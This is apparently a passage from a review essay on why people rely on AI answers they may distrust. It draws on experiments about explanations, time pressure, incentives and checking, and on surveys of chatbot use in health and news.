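*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

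Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the hard ones when the path was highlighted. This fits the model, because a highlighted path helps little when someone can solve a small maze at a glance, but in a 50 by 50 maze, checking the path takes much less effort than solving the maze.

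When the researchers instead wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong suggestions than they did with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. An explanation doesn't make checking easier if reading it takes as long as doing the task, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance.

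In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the test was very small, but it suggests that people seldom use an answer once they can plainly see it is wrong. The student who hands in a number that is certain to be wrong is in a different position, with no equally easy alternative. A participant who rejected an exit could pick one of the other three at random, with no extra effort and a one in three chance of being right.

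The researchers also estimated what saving effort was worth to people. Participants chose between a suggestion alone, with a reward of 100 credits, and a suggestion with an explanation, with a smaller reward. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlighting than for written directions. That is about two cents, out of a full reward of only ten cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Some of their results could also be explained by people checking the suggestions but missing the errors, since it is easy to lose one's place in a large maze or a long list of directions. But participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that many could have caught more errors if they had tried harder.

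It is also unclear how much of this overreliance was a mistake. In pilot tests, people solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so accepting every suggestion, at 80% accuracy, would have been nearly as accurate and much less work. On these averages, solving the maze is better than accepting the suggestion only when the loss from a wrong answer (L) is greater than e/(0.835 − 0.8), or about 29 times the effort of solving it (e). Most participants received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers. That they checked at all is perhaps more surprising than their overreliance, though a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

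The study is only indirect evidence about people who think poorly of an AI system, because the researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the system simply "the AI", didn't disclose its accuracy, and gave no feedback after the training rounds. The results show that effort affects reliance, but not whether people with a low opinion of the system relied on it to save effort.

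In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations shortened completion times but did not reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it. Participants may have used them to finish sooner rather than to check more carefully.

Research on chatbots gives some support to the idea that the effort of checking an answer affects whether people rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors, many involving chatbots. Source citations and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while general warnings about AI mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers,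 perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

In the model, a warning can make a person doubt an answer more and still leave accepting it as the better option, which is one reason warnings might do so little. Suppose the loss is 50 and the other values are as before, so that the expected loss is 20 for accepting and 26 for checking. A warning that lowers the person's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.5 raises these to 25 and 29.5, so accepting is still better. If p stays at 0.6 and a link to a source cuts v from 12 to 5, the expected loss for checking falls to 19, and checking becomes better. But Blanchard and colleagues also point out that few of the studies measured scepticism directly. When a warning had no effect, it may have failed to make people doubt the answer, or they may have doubted it and used it anyway.

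### Time pressure and expertise

A deadline makes it harder to check an answer or do the work oneself, so it should make people more likely to accept the answer. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides how far a person moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

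The measure may overstate the effect because it counts movement in any direction. Hurried estimates are noisier, and that noise alone could raise it. Some studies in other fields have found more reliance under time pressure, while others have found less.

The countdown did not make harmful changes of mind more common. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. The experts switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong AI prediction 19 times in 280 with the countdown, and equally often without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant because there were so few cases.

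Relying on the AI when rushed was probably sensible overall. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as expected if they were more likely to be right on their own. The study measured how confident the experts were in their estimates, but not what they thought of the AI. It therefore shows that time pressure can increase reliance, but not that it leads people to use advice they rate as poor.

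Experts may rely on AI less when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four with little or none. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that found bias had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two had people with medical training do tasks unlike their normal work. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks also found bias, but much less of it. These three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.

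Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly, which means they had a low L in the model. This is plausible, but experts differ from online workers in other ways that would have the same effect. Experts are more likely to be right on their own, can often do the task faster, and may be able to spot a bad answer at a glance. Comparing the studies cannot separate these explanations, and none of the studies was designed to test them against each other.

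The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues is a partial exception, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists on a task from their own job. But the researchers had encouraged them to trust the system, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

A shortage of time can also change what experts want from an AI system. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This is a reasonable way to save effort, because a clinician can read the evidence once and rely on it for many patients. The evidence helps them estimate how often the tool is right, but they can't use it to identify which predictions are wrong.

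### Costs other than effort

Asking a teaching assistant may take less effort than checking a chatbot's answer, but it can be embarrassing. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them, for fear of being judged or looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but used it heavily because it was private and always available.

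One student knew that AI makes mistakes but said "I use it way more than I probably should". Another called it "terrible at math" but relied on it when stuck at 2 a.m. with nobody else to ask.

The model can include the wait and the embarrassment of asking a teaching assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time and an error means a loss of 50. The average loss is then 2.5 from following the assistant's answer, compared with 20 from accepting the chatbot's. If the student would give up more than 17.5 to avoid the wait and the embarrassment, they are better off using the chatbot, even though they trust it less. At 2 a.m. the assistant isn't available, so the student can only choose between using the chatbot, working alone and giving up.

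Eight interviews can show that some people describe this pattern and what reasons they give for it, but not how common it is, even among computer science students. These eight came from class forums and personal referrals. The researchers didn't record how much the students used AI or report how many mentioned each reason. They also didn't vary privacy or availability to see whether use changed. The students had just compared explanations that included deliberate errors, which may have made them more critical of AI than usual.

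Pal and colleagues describe trust and reliance in education as potentially independent, with trust depending on competence and reliance on social factors. This evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Students could care about both accuracy and embarrassment, and use AI most for questions where a wrong answer does little harm. Heavy use also doesn't mean they accept the answers unchecked.

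### Handing over questions without trying them

Some people hand over a question without trying to answer it themselves. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) gave online participants multiple-choice maths questions that they could answer themselves or outsource to an AI or a human. In the main version of the experiment, participants who outsourced a question had to keep the answer they received. Afterwards, one participant said they usually outsourced "arcane topics that I didn't even bother with". Another said that solving the questions would take time, so "I just end up using the AI or human".

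Saving effort is clearly part of the explanation, but outsourcing was a poor way to earn points. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned nothing, while outsourcing a question to the AI deducted 3 points whether or not the AI was right. On college-level questions the AI was right 51% of the time, so outsourcing earned an average of 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1 points per question. People working alone in a pilot study got 43.5% of these questions right, which would earn an average of 4.35 points. Even guessing randomly among the four options would earn an average of 2.5 points, for about as little effort as outsourcing.

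The 20 participants who could outsource freely got 58% of all the questions right, compared with 59% for the pilot group, so access to help did not noticeably improve their accuracy. It is hard to say whether they were using help they thought was poor. The researchers published only a selection of comments, without saying how many participants agreed, and the comments quoted here cover human help as well as AI. The researchers also did not report how accurate participants thought the AI was. A participant who believed it was right at least three times in four would have expected to earn more on the college questions by outsourcing than by working alone. That participant would have been overtrusting the AI, not using answers they judged to be poor.

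## Low trust and heavy use outside the laboratory

Many people who use chatbots also tell pollsters that they dislike or distrust AI. Most of these polls asked about something other than the quality of chatbots' answers, so they only suggest a rating-use gap on a national scale. A few surveys did ask users how accurate the answers are, and a sizeable minority expressed distrust. All of this evidence comes from individuals' accounts of their own habits or from records of their conversations, so it is not direct evidence about groups.

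### Disliking AI while using it

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half (49%) said they used AI chatbots, and 24% used them every day. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Most (59%) had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

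These percentages don't show how many people both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if the sum is below 100. The 49% and the 40% add up to 89, so it's possible that no chatbot user expects AI to harm society. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults both to use chatbots and to expect harm. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 in the same survey used chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society, so at least 14% of them must do both.

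Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a much larger overlap between concern and use. In a national poll from December 2025, 77% of Americans said they used AI, including 49% who used it at least once a week, and 70% were concerned about its increasing use.

| Opinion | Share who hold it | Share who use AI | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
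| AI will be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues, all adults) | 40% | 49% | 0% |
| AI will be bad for society (same survey, under 30) | 48% | 66% | 14% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies (same survey, all adults) | 59% | 49% | 8% |
| Concerned about increased AI use (Navigator Research) | 70% | 77% | 47% |

Many people use AI despite misgivings, but the misgivings are about its consequences and the companies behind it. Someone who expects AI to put people out of work may think its answers are excellent, and may worry for that reason. These polls mostly measure opinions of AI in general, which may have little to do with opinions of a particular chatbot or answer.

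Opinions of AI companies have even less to do with the quality of answers. In July 2026, Navigator Research polled battleground congressional districts and found that 65% of people viewed AI companies unfavourably. The same share agreed that AI chief executives were "part of a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful products and manipulate politics. Someone with these views can still expect ChatGPT to convert a recipe correctly. The December poll surveyed different people, so the two polls can't show how many AI users dislike the companies.

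Chatbot users generally think chatbots do them some good. In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults said using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt. Half of adults use chatbots, so these figures amount to roughly 61% and 10% of users. The figures for staying informed were similar.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another poll, in which 51% of users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers. This fits the idea that people use chatbots to save effort, but the users were criticising themselves, not the answers. People may feel lazy because the answer was good enough to spare them the work.

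In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and Landymore points out that many workers have to use AI because their bosses want them to. When an employee distrusts a chatbot but uses it because they were told to, saved effort doesn't explain the gap between their rating and their use.

The amount of use is uncertain. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, while Pew had found three months earlier that 49% ever used chatbots. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and question wording probably matters. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and those who use no other AI may or may not count themselves as users.

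The American combination of heavy use and pessimism is also unusual. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup also found people who felt positive about AI but did not trust its results, so asking how people feel about AI is a poor substitute for asking whether they think it is accurate.

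### Users who doubt the accuracy of answers

Health surveys come closer to measuring the gap between how people rate chatbots and how much they use them, because in some surveys people who get health information from chatbots rate its accuracy. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* Of those who got health information from chatbots, 48% called it extremely or very convenient, but only 18% called it extremely or very accurate. Another 23% said it was not too or not at all accurate. Of those who got health information from doctors and other providers, 65% rated it as highly accurate.

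The gap between 48% and 18% suggests that convenience draws people to chatbots more than accuracy does, as the cost model would predict. But most users rated the accuracy in the middle, and it is not surprising that people use a source they find fairly accurate and very convenient. The 23% are more likely to show a gap between how people rate chatbots and how they use them.

Many of those 23% may seldom use chatbots for health. Among people who did so often, 45% rated the information as highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. The average across both groups was 18%, so frequent users can make up only about 16% of the total. The survey's low ratings of accuracy therefore come largely from people who consult chatbots occasionally, as one might expect of people who doubt a source.

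People can also find information helpful without thinking it especially accurate. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, nearly all chatbot health users found the information at least somewhat helpful. A flawed answer might still give someone the name of a condition to look up or a question to ask a doctor. About four in five of these users (28% of all adults, out of the 34% who used chatbots for health) turned to chatbots partly to get information quickly.

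A survey by Gallup and the health organisation West Health is perhaps the strongest evidence that people use a chatbot whose accuracy they distrust. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* covers more than 5,500 American adults surveyed in late 2025. The trust question, reproduced in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, was specifically about accuracy and had five possible answers, from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". Among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 33% trusted it (only 4% strongly), 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it.

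About a third of recent users had consulted a source they said they distrusted. Their use of the system doesn't match their rating of it as a whole, but this doesn't show that they rely on its answers, because people can read an answer without acting on it. More than half of recent users had used AI for research before a doctor's visit, and more than half had done so after one. A doubtful answer does less harm when a doctor will review the problem anyway.

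Among recent users, 14% said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese suggest that many Americans are making healthcare decisions without full confidence in the information. This is reasonable, since so few users trusted it strongly, but people can lack full confidence in information without thinking it is poor. All of the 14% could belong to the 33% who trusted it. Gallup could settle this by reporting how many of the people who distrusted the information skipped a visit because of it.

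The trust question also covered AI health information in general, and people may ask only the questions they think AI handles well. Nutrition and exercise was the most common subject, which 59% of recent users had asked about, while 38% had researched a diagnosis or condition. Someone who distrusts chatbots' diagnoses but asks for a stretching routine would count as a distrustful user without having used any answer they doubted.

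For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all, so they may use one even if they rate a doctor's advice far above it. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI for health information.

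The pattern is similar for news, though most users have less at stake. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 35% of American adults ever got news from chatbots as of August 2026, and that 57% of this group said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. These users had noticed errors but had not given up chatbots altogether. However, most of the 35% got news this way only rarely, and just 1% of adults called chatbots their preferred source. People who sometimes come across errors may also still think that most answers are right.

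### Regular users trust chatbots more

Surveys that measure both trust in chatbots and use of them usually find that people who trust chatbots more also use them more. Trust would make little difference to use if people commonly used chatbots they distrusted. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Participants rated their trust in information from chatbots and five other sources on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, but only 38% did on personal relationships.

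Using a chatbot at least once a week was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Depending on the topic, the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.27 to 4.54 times as high for these regular users as for others, after allowing for age, gender, education and politics. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds four times as high don't make someone four times as likely to trust chatbots. About 68% of the sample were regular users, so if two-thirds of the whole sample trusted chatbots on some topic, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that roughly 77% of regular users and 45% of the others did.

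That difference is large, but it would still leave nearly a quarter of regular users with little or no trust on a typical topic. These users are not necessarily using answers they think are poor, because Enock and Margetts randomly assigned each participant two of the six topics, whether or not they had ever asked a chatbot about them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write code but would never ask it about an election would count as a regular user with low trust.

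The survey also shows how a national average can combine groups with different views. Regular users scored nearly 19 points higher than other participants on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean expecting chatbots to do more good than harm. Reports that a country both uses AI heavily and dislikes it may partly reflect enthusiasts who use it and sceptics who don't. Non-users could also strongly influence Gallup's results. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho expected that in many countries large numbers of people would have heard of AI but never used it.

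Gallup found the same association between trust and use across most of its 37 countries, and its trust question was specifically about accurate information. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the direction of the relationship was unknown. People who trust AI may use it more, or using it may build their trust. Or people who get bad answers may give up, leaving mostly satisfied people among the regular users. If distrustful people stop using chatbots, the rating-use gap closes by itself, but if regular use raises trust whether or not the answers are good, the gap could turn into ordinary overtrust.

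Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, so the sample was probably more comfortable with technology than the British public. About 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Trust may therefore be lower in the country as a whole than in the sample, although this difference wouldn't obviously create a link between trust and use.

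Even in this fairly trusting sample, people generally trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a readily available source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. The graduate students gave Pal and colleagues a similar reason for avoiding teaching assistants. This reason for using chatbots may be more common than levels of outright distrust would suggest, because a person can rank a chatbot below the alternatives without rating it as poor.

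### Checking answers

Using a chatbot one distrusts does little harm if one checks its answers, and many users say they do. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students in technical subjects. About two-thirds of the respondents used chatbots daily, and about 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Only 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, while 47% chose the midpoint and 16% disagreed. One participant described the chatbot as "a decent but dumb and silly machine".

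These people use chatbots heavily and trust them moderately, but most say they double-check the answers. If trust and checking were unrelated, only about 8 of the 153 would both distrust chatbots and not report double-checking (16% of the 33% who didn't report it). The sample included only frequent users, however, so it would have missed anyone who distrusted chatbots enough to stop using them.

Pyae found no detectable relationship between trust and checking, with a correlation of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae interprets this as evidence that checking is a routine habit, which people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot. The result could also mean that people who distrust a chatbot are no more likely to check its answers than people who trust it.

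Both conclusions are uncertain. When Pyae excluded five participants who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This is still not statistically significant, but it is compatible with people checking modestly less as their trust rises. The survey also measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may exaggerate how often they check because checking seems responsible. By contrast, KFF's polling found that few users of social media and AI try to verify information, perhaps because most are confident that they can tell what is true.

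Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-report. In Biswas and Lin's records, 28.7% of replies questioned or disputed a checkable claim. This is far below Pyae's 67%, but that figure is the share of people who describe themselves as checkers, not the share of replies. Someone who checks one answer in four, choosing the ones that matter, could honestly say that they double-check before acting.

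The conversation records also miss any checking that happens elsewhere. On the other hand, Biswas and Lin counted a reply such as "Are you sure?" as checking, although it only sends the user back to the system that made the claim. The answers often gave users little else to check the claim against. About 32% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

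Visible scepticism also varied widely between conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five replies to checkable claims. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned or disputed the chatbot in at least 71% of those replies, so the average of 28.7% is higher than the rate in many of the others. Conversations that began with a request for technical help or information were more than twice as likely to be in that tenth as those that began with a writing task. Similarly, 68% of Pyae's participants said they always verify factual content, while 37% said the same of creative ideas. Both the records and the self-reports therefore indicate that people check more when an answer can be plainly wrong, though they don't establish how often people check.

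Numbers can be plainly wrong too, but only 52% of Pyae's participants said they always verify them. The conversation records are least informative about the people who don't. Biswas and Lin could classify an answer only if the user replied to it, so they excluded the last answer in a conversation when the user left without replying. A student who asks for the speed of sound, copies the number into a report and closes the window would be counted in neither the 28.7% nor the remainder.

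## How an available answer weakens checking

A student who copies a number from a chatbot and closes the window may never have considered whether the number was right. A fluent answer arrives before the student has worked out what to think, so the student never forms a firm rating of it. This differs from the rating-use gap, where the student doubts the answer but uses it anyway. The finished lab report looks the same in both cases, but the remedy may differ, because a student who never assessed the answer needs a reason to assess it rather than a reason to act on existing doubts.

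Several experiments have measured what people do when an AI answer is within reach. All of them tested people working alone.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model almost always got them wrong.

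In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from the model. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

The third experiment added confidence ratings. Without AI, participants' average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100, and they got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, because even participants without AI declined only 17% of the questions.

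In the last two experiments, the researchers dropped the confidence ratings and varied how the advice appeared. When participants had to ask for it, access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 32% to 2%. When it appeared automatically beside every question, they fell from 35% to 1%. Unrequested advice therefore had about the same effect as requested advice, which matters because search engines and writing assistants often display suggestions nobody asked for. However, participants who had the choice asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so both groups saw nearly the same amount of advice. The comparison is therefore of little use for predicting how unrequested advice affects people who would rather not consult AI.

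Across the three experiments for which Marcoccia and colleagues report accuracy, AI advice reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. The advice therefore replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the experiment where people could request advice, wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, from 40% to 87%. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and correct answers by 17, so a good part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have been right.

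Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the turtle's color, and "a car" as the vehicle another character drives. Someone who had never seen *Momo* could guess that the turtle is green and be right, but would be wrong if they copied the model's claim that the car was a Fiat 500.

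The researchers suggest that having a fluent answer at hand makes people less strict about how much they need to know before they respond. Participants may also have been as strict as ever and believed the AI. When there is no penalty for errors, anyone with a possible answer may as well give it, even if they think it is probably wrong, and the AI supplied a possible answer to every question. But the high confidence ratings suggest that most participants thought the AI's answers were right. If so, their behavior is closer to ordinary overtrust than to using answers they judged to be poor. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the AI.

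### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, like Jones and colleagues' sourdough question. Some participants could open a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

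The first of the three experiments took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No access to the chatbot | 45.8% |
| Access, chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Access, chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

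Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although it was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give to these puzzles, and participants without the chatbot missed more than half of them. Many of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer might therefore have reached it alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though that average includes people who never opened the chatbot.

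Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing how they reasoned. Across the three experiments, when participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and otherwise gave a different wrong answer. The researchers counted the whole 73.2% as cognitive surrender, but some of these participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others may have already reached the same wrong answer themselves and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation, which is a kind of checking, though it didn't help here.

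Participants who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation more trust. This suggests that overtrust is a large part of the explanation, since trust should matter little if people mostly use answers from a source they distrust. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, but participants in that experiment never learned which answers were right, so the chatbot's errors can't have affected their trust much.

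Participants who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking also did better on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, but perhaps only because they opened it less often. After opening it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made people worse at solving puzzles alone, but it did not make them follow the chatbot more. They followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. A deadline leaves less time for checking an answer, but also for opening a chatbot and reading its reply. When participants rejected a wrong answer under time pressure, they were less likely to find the right one.

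### Paying people to be accurate

If people accept AI answers because they have no reason to assess them, rewarding accuracy should help. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by offering some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, and paying nothing for "I don't know". In the last two experiments, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

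| | No AI, no incentive | No AI, incentive | AI, no incentive | AI, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", advice on request | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct, advice on request | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| "I don't know", automatic advice | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, automatic advice | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The incentive made participants with AI somewhat more accurate and more willing to admit ignorance, but most of the AI's effect remained. When advice was available on request, participants with the incentive asked for it on 4.53 questions instead of 5.27. Asking less can't explain the improvement when advice was automatic, because everyone then saw an AI answer to every question, so some participants must have rejected an answer that was already on the screen.

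Under these terms, a participant who is right with probability p gains an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) cents by answering, so answering pays only if p is above 0.5. Participants without AI judged this fairly well. In the experiment with advice on request, they got 27% right and 32% wrong, for an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, for a loss of about 36 cents. They could have avoided the loss by saying "I don't know" every time. But in the earlier experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI and the same incentive were 73.5% confident on average, which would make answering seem worthwhile.

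In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers, so they were not simply more suspicious of all its answers.

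However, incentives and feedback also improved people's own reasoning. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. Bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without incentives and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. This comparison is imprecise because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it gives no sign that incentives and feedback made access to a faulty chatbot less harmful overall.

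It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the money. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback alone made participants warier of a bad advisor, and people can learn from feedback, but not from money, that the last answer was wrong.

### Overestimating one's own score

People who accept answers without assessing them should also have trouble judging how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical problems from the American Law School Admission Test. People scored about 3 points better with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, according to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). A second experiment with 452 people produced similar results.

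Aalto University, which led the research, adds in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that participants could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately, but still overestimated it. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and many copied in the question and accepted the answer.

The researchers interpret the single prompts as blind trust, which goes a little far because a person can check an answer by rereading the problem, without typing anything. Participants' overestimates of their scores are better evidence, because careful checking should have revealed more of the errors. But people often overestimate their performance without AI too, so the AI may not have caused the whole 4-point overestimate.

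Participants who knew more about AI were more overconfident. Knowing how a language model works may not help someone recognise a bad argument about a logic problem, and it may make them feel they have used the tool well.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested whether showing people more of an AI's reasoning helps them assess its answers. They gave 559 people similar problems. Participants who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

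### Checking when web search is open

Chatbot users outside the laboratory can usually look an answer up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search Google with a button, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

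Most participants visited ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63 people). Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sources. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

Participants also still depended heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the correct option were nearly eight times as high when it had given them the correct answer. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results conflict. Searching for the mirror question, for example, brings up many pages about elephants, although dolphins passed the test earlier. Checking might have worked better on questions with clearer sources.

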